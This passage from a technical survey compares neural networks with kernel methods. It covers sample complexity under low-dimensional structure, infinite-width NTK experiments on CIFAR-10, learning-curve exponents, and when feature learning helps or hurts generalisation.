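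The general bound, however, contains a factor of (log n)^(d+1), which is about 10^115 for a million samples and d = 100. If the inputs lie on a smooth surface, the power drops to ϱ + 1, but with ϱ = 2 and α = 1 the bound still reaches 0.1 only at about 2 × 10^10 samples, ignoring other constants. The logarithmic factors probably come from the proof. Hamm and Steinwart cite a nearest-neighbour result with the same exponent and no logarithms for α up to 1, although that method requires knowing ϱ and α.

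On a curved surface, the standard Gaussian kernel approximation does not improve as the target becomes smoother than two derivatives, because the curvature adds an error. Lei, Shi and Yuan (2026), in *High-Order Gaussian Approximation of Besov Functions on Manifolds*, remove this error by adding and subtracting Gaussian approximations with several bandwidths. For classification with the logistic loss, they prove rates whose exponents depend on the surface's dimension ϱ and not on d. The powers of the logarithms depend only on ϱ.

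Kernels that adapt in this way match networks only on targets with no structure beyond smoothness. For whole-number ϱ, Hamm and Steinwart's rate is optimal up to logarithmic factors, so no network can have a faster rate over the whole class. A network can do better only on targets with additional structure, such as dependence on a single direction within the surface.

For real images, even the dimension of the surface may be too high. *Learning with Shallow Neural Networks on Cluster-Structured Features* (Cornacchia and Massoulié, 2026) cites estimates of about 15 for MNIST, a dataset of 784-pixel handwritten digits, and about 50 for CIFAR-10. By the rate for targets with bounded slope, an excess risk of 0.1 would require about 3 × 10^8 samples for MNIST and 10^26 for CIFAR-10. Neither dataset has more than 60,000 training images, so methods that do well on them must be exploiting more than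 low-dimensional inputs and a bounded slope.

The results for inputs that lie exactly on a low-dimensional surface are also sensitive to noise in the remaining directions. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 in each of 10,000 coordinates puts any two inputs at least about 1.4 apart. A Gaussian kernel with a bandwidth of 0.1 is then close to zero for every pair of inputs, so it can't resolve fine detail along the surface.

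### Networks also learn faster

Gradient descent also benefits when the inputs vary more in one direction than in the others. *Learning in the Presence of Low-dimensional Structure* (Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues, 2023) studies inputs with variance 1 + θ along a direction u and variance 1 in every other direction, so the effective dimension is about d/θ. The target is g(u·x), with u·x rescaled to variance 1, where g is a polynomial of degree p with information exponent k ≤ p. The paper proves that kernel ridge regression needs about (d/θ)^p samples, while slightly more than (d/θ)^k are enough for a two-layer ReLU network that takes one large gradient step on its hidden weights and then fits its output weights.

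For example, if d = 10,000 and the link has a quadratic and a cubic part, then k = 2 and p = 3. For evenly spread inputs, the kernel's count is 10^12 and the network's is 10^8. For θ = 100, the counts are 10^6 and 10^4, so the network's advantage shrinks from a factor of 10,000 to a factor of 100.

The network benefits because a random neuron responds more strongly to the relevant direction from the start. The useful part of its first gradient is proportional to

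√(1+θ) · (√(1+θ) · u·w)^(k−1),

where w is the initial weight vector and u·w is about 1/√d. With d = 10,000, the quantity in brackets is about 0.01 for evenly spread inputs and 0.1 for θ = 100. This also gives a likely reason why the networks of Ghorbani and colleagues did worse when the signal directions stood out less.

In simulations with five samples per dimension, the variance at which each method began to learn matched these formulas. For links with k = p, such as z³ − 3z, the kernel and the network needed the same variance. This is true only for a single gradient step, because reusing the data lets a network learn z³ − 3z from far fewer samples.

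Ba and colleagues point out that neither method is the best choice when the relevant direction is known to stand out in the inputs. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which the inputs vary most, without using the labels. With d = 10,000, θ = 100 and 1,000 samples, the standard formula for its accuracy gives a squared overlap of about 0.9 between its top direction and u. After projection onto that direction, the problem is close to regression on one variable. PCA followed by kernel regression is still linear in the labels, because the projection depends only on the inputs. So a linear estimator can get past the barrier for rotation-invariant kernels when the inputs reveal the relevant direction.

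Cornacchia and Massoulié study a more extreme form of redundancy, in which the d input coordinates are split into N groups. Each group has a hidden sign (1 or −1), and every coordinate in the group is a noisy copy of that sign. The label is any function of the N signs. They prove that a two-layer network with a polynomial activation function, trained one layer at a time, needs a number of samples that grows only like (log d)² when N is fixed and the copies are accurate enough. If the label is the product of four signs and the inputs are independent, gradient training needs about d³ samples, or 10^12 for d = 10,000. For the grouped inputs, their formulas give about 9 million samples for an average error of 0.1, ignoring constants, and this number hardly changes with d.

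The same redundancy makes the problem easy for much simpler methods. Suppose there are four groups of equal size and each coordinate has the wrong sign with probability 0.1. Two inputs with the same four hidden signs agree on about 82% of their coordinates, and two that differ in one hidden sign agree on about 66%. With 10,000 coordinates, chance fluctuations are well below one percentage point, so the nearest training example almost always has the right label once all 16 combinations have appeared, which takes about 54 samples on average. The theorem shows that gradient descent can use the redundancy, but not that networks outperform linear estimators.

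When the low-dimensional signal in the inputs is weaker, the problem is harder, and a gap between neural networks and kernel methods can reappear. In 2021, Maria Refinetti and co-authors used a non-rigorous calculation to study four overlapping clusters whose labels are the product of two hidden signs. They found that a two-layer network can learn the labels from a weaker signal than a random feature model needs.

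### Relevant directions that do not stand out

Networks keep their advantage over kernels when the inputs vary no more along the relevant directions than along the others. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 directions have variance 100 and the rest have variance 1, but the target is a quadratic function of a few of the low-variance directions. The total variance is about 20,000 and each relevant direction has variance 1, so the effective dimension, calculated as above, is about 20,000. The kernel then needs about 4 × 10^8 samples, more than if the variance were the same in every direction. PCA makes matters worse, because it keeps the 100 high-variance directions and discards the relevant ones.

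A network trained on the raw inputs has a similar difficulty at first. Its gradient is a weighted sum of the inputs, so it tends to point in directions where the inputs are large, whether or not those directions affect the labels. There is little theory for this case. Most analyses of feature learning still assume inputs with little or no structure, according to *Spectral Gradient Descent Mitigates Anisotropy-Driven Misalignment* (2026). That paper studies networks with quadratic neurons on inputs that are much larger in a few directions, and finds that modified updates that act on the weight matrix as a whole speed up training.

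When the inputs are Gaussian and n is well above d, one can estimate the variance in every direction and rescale the inputs so that all directions vary equally. This rescaling uses no labels, and it restores the evenly spread inputs of the earlier theorems, along with the network's full advantage over rotation-invariant kernels.

Ghorbani and colleagues tested a similar case on images by replacing only the lowest frequencies of each image with random noise that had the same mean and covariance. The highest-variance directions in the data then carried no information about the label. As they replaced more of the frequencies, kernels lost accuracy on Fashion-MNIST much faster than fully connected networks with two or three layers.

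On CIFAR-10, replacing the 16 lowest of the 1,024 frequencies in each colour channel lowered a small convolutional network's accuracy from 87.7% to 84.7%, and that of its neural tangent kernel from 77.6% to 58.2%. The other frequencies evidently held enough information about the class for the network to remain accurate, but the kernel lost more than 19 points.

The kernel's similarity measure still gave the randomised frequencies a large weight, whereas the network could learn to ignore them. The theorem doesn't cover this case exactly, because a convolutional kernel is not rotation-invariant. The kernel was also already 10 points behind the network on the original photographs, so hidden directions don't explain the whole gap.

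## How networks and kernels compare on real data

When networks and kernels are trained on the same images, convolutional networks usually beat the kernels derived from them, while fully connected networks often do worse than their own kernels. The theorems cannot settle this comparison, because nobody knows whether a photograph's label depends on only a few directions in pixel space.

### Infinitely wide networks on CIFAR-10

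A convolutional network slides small filters over an image and uses the same weights at every position. Like a fully connected network, it has a neural tangent kernel that describes it at infinite width. Many networks also use pooling, which here means averaging each filter's responses over the whole image before the last layer. Researchers had believed that computing the exact kernel of a network with pooling would take too much computation for a dataset the size of CIFAR-10. *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (Arora, Du and colleagues, 2019) presented an algorithm that can do it.

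They compared each kernel with a network that had the same layers and 1,024 filters per layer. To keep the comparison close, they trained the networks on squared error, without data augmentation, batch normalisation or weight decay. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, where random guessing would give 10.

| Layers | Network | Its kernel | Network with pooling | Its kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
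| 3 | 60.0 | 64.5 | 63.8 | 70.5 |
| 4 | 60.2 | 65.5 | 80.9 | 75.9 |
| 6 | 64.1 | 66.0 | 83.8 | 76.7 |
| 11 | 69.5 | 65.9 | 82.9 | 77.4 |
| 21 | 75.6 | 64.1 | 83.3 | 77.1 |

The kernels were more accurate than shallow networks but less accurate than deep ones. Without pooling, extra layers raised the network's accuracy from 60% to 76%, while the kernel's stayed between 64% and 66%. With pooling, the network stopped improving after six layers.

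Pooling made a larger difference than feature learning in some comparisons. It raised the accuracy of the 11-layer kernel by 11.5 percentage points, twice the gap between that kernel and its network. Arora and colleagues report the networks' best result over three learning rates, which slightly favours the networks. They conclude that theories of the lazy regime probably cannot fully explain the success of neural networks.

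### What tuning and augmentation change

Leaving out weight decay and data augmentation makes the comparison clean but puts the networks at a disadvantage. Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues (*Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks*, 2020) started from plain networks trained with a small learning rate and added common training practices one at a time. They used a three-layer fully connected network and eight-layer convolutional networks, again on CIFAR-10. The table shows test accuracy in per cent. The tuned networks could use weight decay, larger learning rates and early stopping. Augmentation adds flipped and shifted copies of the training images.

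| Architecture | One plain network | Average of 64 plain networks | Best tuned network | Kernel | Tuned network, augmented data | Kernel, augmented data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 46 | 58 | 55 | 58 | 69 | 62 |
| Convolutional, no pooling | 61 | 71 | 77 | 67 | 86 | 73 |
| Convolutional, pooling | 81 | 85 | 84 | 77 | 87 | 85 |

The plain fully connected network was 12 points behind its kernel. Tuning did not close the gap, but averaging the predictions of 64 networks with different random initial weights did. Lee and colleagues infer that these networks fall short mainly because the trained predictor depends on its random starting point, a source of error that the infinite-width kernel does not have.

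Augmentation reversed the order, putting the fully connected network seven points ahead of its kernel. This is weak evidence about feature learning, because the two methods used the extra images differently. A network can train on a fresh variant of every image in each pass through the data. Kernel regression on a greatly enlarged dataset takes too much computation, so Lee and colleagues averaged 32 to 50 kernel predictors, each fitted to one augmented copy of the data.

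The convolutional network without pooling gained most from tuning. Weight decay combined with early stopping raised its accuracy from 61% to 76%, above the kernel's 67%. One likely reason is that the kernel cannot benefit from weight sharing, because without pooling, the infinite-width limit of a convolutional network is the same whether or not the filters share their weights across positions. A finite network can benefit from it, but the experiments suggest that it does so only when training takes it far from the lazy regime.

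With pooling, the gap between the kernel and the network depends on how the images are preprocessed. Whitening rescales the directions of the input space to have equal variance. Full whitening hurt both methods, but partial whitening raised the kernel's accuracy from 77% to 83%, within two points of a network trained on similarly whitened images. Making the variances more equal should not help a kernel if the label depends only on the directions with the most variance, so the gain suggests that some useful information is in directions with less variance, to which the kernel had given little weight.

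Vaishaal Shankar and co-authors reached 89.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a convolutional kernel that does not correspond to any finite-width network, though Lee and colleagues note that the kernel was tuned on the test set. That is higher than any network in the table, but those networks were simple by the standards of the time. Networks with residual connections had passed 95% by 2016.

### The cost of a large kernel

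Computing a convolutional kernel with pooling requires comparing every pixel position in one image with every position in the other. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 images of 1,024 pixels each, including the test images, so the full table of comparisons has about 6 × 10^7 rows and as many columns. Lee and colleagues put the computing time at about 1,200 hours on a graphics processor. That time grows with the square of the number of images, so a dataset with twenty times as many images of the same size would take about 480,000 hours, or 55 years, on one processor. The time to solve for the kernel coefficients grows with the cube of the number of training images.

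Rounding errors are another obstacle. The table of similarities between training images has many tiny eigenvalues, and with pooling they shrink quickly as the dataset grows. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, the smallest fall below the rounding error at around 10,000 images, and the predictions become unreliable without a larger ridge penalty or 64-bit numbers.

These computational demands explain why most exact comparisons stop at tens of thousands of images. The computation a network needs for each pass over the data grows only in proportion to the number of images, so in practice networks train on datasets too large for exact kernels of this kind. This advantage is computational and would exist even if the two methods had the same error at every sample size.

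### How fast the error falls

The curse of dimensionality concerns how error falls as the sample grows, which cannot be judged from accuracy at a single sample size. In *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022) therefore measured whole learning curves on the task of telling dogs from horses. This required far more images than CIFAR-10 contains, so they used CIFAR-5m, a set of more than five million synthetic images from a generative model trained on CIFAR-10.

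One experiment compared a convolutional network with 64 filters in its first layer with two kernels, its infinite-width NTK and the NTK of the finite network at its random initial weights. All three used the squared error, the same optimiser and the best stopping time. The share of test images misclassified fell roughly like n^(-β), where n is the number of training images.

| Method | Exponent β | Data needed to halve the error |
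|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 0.307 | 10 times as much |
| Infinite-width NTK | 0.213 | 26 times as much |
| NTK of the untrained network | 0.185 | 42 times as much |

If these slopes continue, a thousandfold increase in data almost doubles the ratio of the infinite-width kernel's error to the network's. The network's advantage grows with sample size, as the theory predicts, but slowly. In the theorems about hidden directions, the number of samples required grows as a higher power of d for the kernel than for the network, so at some sample sizes the network is almost perfect while the kernel has learned little. The image data show no gap that large.

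The network's exponent stayed above the kernel's 0.21 to 0.22 under many changes to the training method and the number of filters. Raising the learning rate threefold gave an exponent of 0.333, and lowering it tenfold gave 0.262. Training on the full dataset at every step, removing momentum and removing early stopping each gave between 0.29 and 0.31. Networks with 16 and 1,024 filters had exponents of about 0.28.

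Vyas and colleagues chose a scaling of the weights that makes a network lazy at infinite width, so the network and its kernel must eventually agree as the width grows. With 4,000 training images, the network's error first fell with width and then rose towards the kernel's. The rise was clearer in networks with up to 4,096 filters trained on 1,000 photographs of house-number digits, labelled odd or even. In this scaling, feature learning is an effect of limited width, and a wider network can be worse. The comparison is deliberately limited to a network and its own NTK, so it does not show whether some other kernel would match the network's slope.

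### When the kernel stops changing

Many of the proofs about hidden directions analyze an algorithm that trains the hidden weights first and then fits the output weights, and this second step amounts to regression with a fixed kernel. We can test whether real networks also train in two phases by computing the NTK from the current weights at different points in training. If they do, the NTK should change early and then settle.

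Vyas and colleagues cite earlier papers suggesting that the NTK changes rapidly early in training and then more slowly. One is *Deep learning versus kernel learning* (2020), a large study of how the loss landscape and the NTK evolve together. But when Vyas and colleagues extracted the kernel at many points during training and fitted the full training set with each one, the test error kept improving at a steady rate through most of training.

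They also tested how much data the features need. They trained networks on between 1,000 and about a million images, extracted the kernel at the end of training, and fitted each kernel to 500 images. Kernels from networks trained on more images did better, with no sign of levelling off. When they instead fixed the network's training set size and fitted the extracted kernel to increasingly large samples, the slope of its learning curve remained worse than the network's.

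This result fits better with a target that has many relevant directions of decreasing importance, where larger samples reveal weaker ones, than with a target that depends on a few directions of similar strength. With only a few such directions, the network's kernel would gain little from more data once the network had found them all. The result could also mean that the network keeps refining features that are not directions in pixel space.

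### When learning features hurts

Feature learning can increase the test error of fully connected networks on images. In *Learning sparse features can lead to overfitting in neural networks*, Petrini, Vanden-Eijnden and colleagues (2022) trained such networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 and compared the feature-learning regime with the lazy regime, for which they used the exact NTK. The networks that learned features had higher test error on all three datasets. The results were averaged over random initialisations, so this gap is not explained by the initialisation noise to which Lee and colleagues attribute the poor performance of single networks.

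Their explanation starts from the number of neurons that a trained network uses. With weight decay or very small initial weights, a two-layer ReLU network ends up with neurons pointing in at most about n different directions, however wide it is. Such a sparse network is well suited to a target with a few creases in particular places, but poorly suited to one that is smooth or constant along many directions, because a smooth function needs neurons spread evenly over all directions.

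The extreme case is a constant target on a circle, fitted by a network without offsets. Equally weighted neurons pointing in every direction add up to an exact constant. With only eight evenly spaced neurons, the gap between the sum's highest and lowest points is about 8% of its average. The gap shrinks like the inverse square of the number of neurons, so eighty neurons reduce it about a hundredfold. The kernel predictor is also a sum of about n terms, but in higher dimensions each term is smoother than a ReLU neuron.

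To quantify this, Petrini and colleagues study targets drawn at random on the unit sphere in d dimensions, with no preferred directions and labels without noise. The parameter ν measures the smoothness of the target and roughly counts its derivatives. The excess risk falls like n^(-β), where

β = min(2d, 2ν)/(d − 1) for the NTK,

β = min(d + 2, 2ν)/(d − 1) for the network that learns features.

The two rates are the same if ν is at most d/2 + 1. For smoother targets, the kernel's rate is faster, except on the circle (d = 2), where the rates are always equal. The table gives the exponents for very smooth targets.

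| Dimension d | NTK | Feature learning | Smoothness above which the rates differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.0 | 4.0 | never |
| 3 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.75 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.3 | 6 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 1.03 | 51 |

The derivation is partly heuristic for d above 2, but simulations with constant targets in two, three and five dimensions agree with it. The result does not contradict the theorems in which networks outperform kernels, since these targets have no low-dimensional structure for a network to find. Neither method suffers from the curse of dimensionality here, because the targets are so smooth that both exponents exceed 1.

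The argument is less secure for photographs than for spheres. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, and if that were the dimension, the rates would differ only for targets with more than 393 derivatives. Petrini and colleagues instead measured how much a trained predictor's output changes under small smooth deformations, relative to its change under random noise of the same size. These deformations shift each pixel by about one position and hardly ever change what an image shows. The lazy predictors were less sensitive to them on all three datasets.

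This sensitivity to deformations correlates strongly with test error across many architectures, which makes the explanation plausible but does not prove that the sensitivity causes the higher error. Feature learning also helped on these images, because the networks learned to ignore pixels near the edges, but the harm outweighed this benefit. Modern convolutional networks, by contrast, become less sensitive to deformations when they learn features, and Petrini and colleagues say that nobody has a sufficient explanation for this. Much of the theory concerns fully connected networks, for which feature learning can be a drawback on images.

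### Predicting a kernel's learning curve

The effective dimension in the spiked covariates model of Ghorbani and colleagues roughly explains why kernels do well on images. *Predicting Kernel Regression Learning Curves from Only Raw Data Statistics* (Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into numerical predictions for real datasets, using only the covariance matrix of the images and an estimate of how the target splits into polynomials.

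The first step is to rotate the images to their principal directions, along which their coordinates are uncorrelated. Let γ_i be the variance along direction i and z_i the image's coordinate in that direction, rescaled to variance 1. A rotation-invariant kernel learns Hermite polynomials in the z_i in order of priority, highest first. A polynomial's priority is the product of the γ_i for the directions it involves, each repeated according to the polynomial's degree in z_i, times a constant that depends on the total degree. If two directions have variances of 0.3 and 0.1, the product of their coordinates has a priority proportional to 0.03. For two directions with variance 0.01 each, it is proportional to 0.0001, so the kernel learns that product much later, although both products are quadratic.

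Karkada and colleagues prove this for Gaussian inputs in certain limits, where the kernel is much wider than the data. Photographs are not Gaussian, but the formula still predicted the priorities well on CIFAR-5m, house-number digits and small ImageNet pictures. Combined with known formulas for kernel ridge regression, it also predicted the error at each sample size, including constants, for tasks such as distinguishing vehicles from animals. It worked less well on MNIST and a table of mushroom characteristics, whose distributions are further from Gaussian.

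The variance of image data is concentrated in a few directions. Karkada and colleagues measure this by dividing the square of the total variance by the sum of the squared variances in the individual directions, which gives the number of directions when all have equal variance. For CIFAR-5m, whose images have 3,072 coordinates, the result is about 9, so a kernel faces a much lower-dimensional problem than the number of pixels suggests.

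Functions that are easier for a kernel to learn also seem to be easier for networks, to some extent. Karkada and colleagues trained three-layer fully connected networks in the feature-learning regime on single Hermite polynomials of the CIFAR-5m images. The training time was roughly proportional to one over the square root of the kernel's priority, so a polynomial with a hundredth of the priority took about ten times as long. Even with feature learning, training time still depended on the variances of the inputs. However, the experiment measured training time on a stream of fresh images, not how many images a network needs when it can reuse them.

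### Kernels that adapt, on tables and images

Recursive Feature Machines, which reshape their kernel using the gradients of their own predictor, have had their best results on tabular data, where each input is a row of unrelated measurements. Radhakrishnan and colleagues reported state-of-the-art accuracy for them on a benchmark of 121 tabular datasets. In 2025 Daniel Beaglehole, David Holzmüller, Radhakrishnan and Belkin introduced a successor called xRFM. It splits the data with a tree and fits a separate machine in each part, so that different features can matter in different regions and no single kernel table becomes too large. In a comparison with 31 other methods, including boosted decision trees and a pretrained neural network, xRFM had the best results across 100 regression datasets and was competitive with the best methods across 200 classification datasets.

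This kind of kernel suits tabular data because the columns are often meaningful on their own and some matter far more than others, so reweighting the inputs captures much of what there is to learn. In a photograph, by contrast, individual pixels mean almost nothing, and useful features such as edges can appear anywhere.

*Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* tests a kernel-like method that builds features in several layers. The procedure replaces gradient descent with linear algebra, and each layer works as follows:

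1. Average the outer product of the current features with themselves over the training set, weighting each example by its label.
2. Keep the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues in absolute value, together with the direction that correlates best with the label.
3. Pass the projections onto these directions through random weights and a nonlinearity to obtain the next layer's features.

A linear fit on the last layer gives the prediction. On CIFAR-10 images sorted into animals and vehicles, three fully connected layers of this kind had a lower test error than ridge regression and than random features with the same number of layers. With few images, or early in training, the method matched or beat gradient descent, but gradient descent overtook it when given more images and more steps. A convolutional version produced colour and edge filters like those in the first layers of trained networks.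 The paper presents this work as a test of its theory, not as a competitive way to train.

Keeping more eigenvectors did not always lower the test error, and the best number to keep stayed the same or rose with the number of images. A relevant direction that correlates weakly with the label can be distinguished from noise only in a larger sample. To check this explanation, the experiment compared each eigenvector computed from n images with its counterpart computed from 60,000. The two began to match close to the sample size that the theory predicted.

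### The dimension that nobody measured

None of these comparisons measures the relevant dimension r of the task, on which the theorems depend, and r cannot be inferred from the learning curves. Suppose we treat the classification error in the dogs-and-horses experiment as an excess risk and set its exponent equal to the classical 2s/(2s+d), where s is the number of derivatives and d is an unknown dimension. The network's exponent of 0.307 then implies that d is about 4.5 times s, and the kernel's 0.213 implies about 7.4 times. Each exponent determines only the ratio of d to s, so the network's could come from 4.5 dimensions and one derivative or from 45 dimensions and ten derivatives.

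In the worst case for 3,072 dimensions and one derivative, halving the error would take about 10^462 times as much data, but the kernel needs 26 times as much. So the kernel also avoids the worst of the curse on these images, and the network's advantage is that its error falls faster as the amount of data grows.

The polynomial decomposition of Karkada and colleagues comes closer to describing the task, but it uses the directions in which the images vary rather than those on which the label depends. If the label were the square of a single combination of 100 principal directions, the decomposition would contain 5,050 quadratic terms, although the label would depend on only one direction (r = 1). The number of eigenvectors the filtering method retains depends on the labels, but also on the sample size and the random features in the earlier layers.

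A small r may not be the right description of a photograph. Shifting a picture by one pixel changes almost every input coordinate but not the label, and a dog can appear anywhere in the frame, so no small set of fixed directions in pixel space is likely to identify it. Pooling builds in tolerance to shifts, and it improved the kernels of Arora and colleagues by 6 to 13 points without any feature learning. In the image experiments, the designers built part of the target's structure into the architecture of both the kernels and the networks, whereas in the multi-index theorems the learning method has to discover the structure from the labels.
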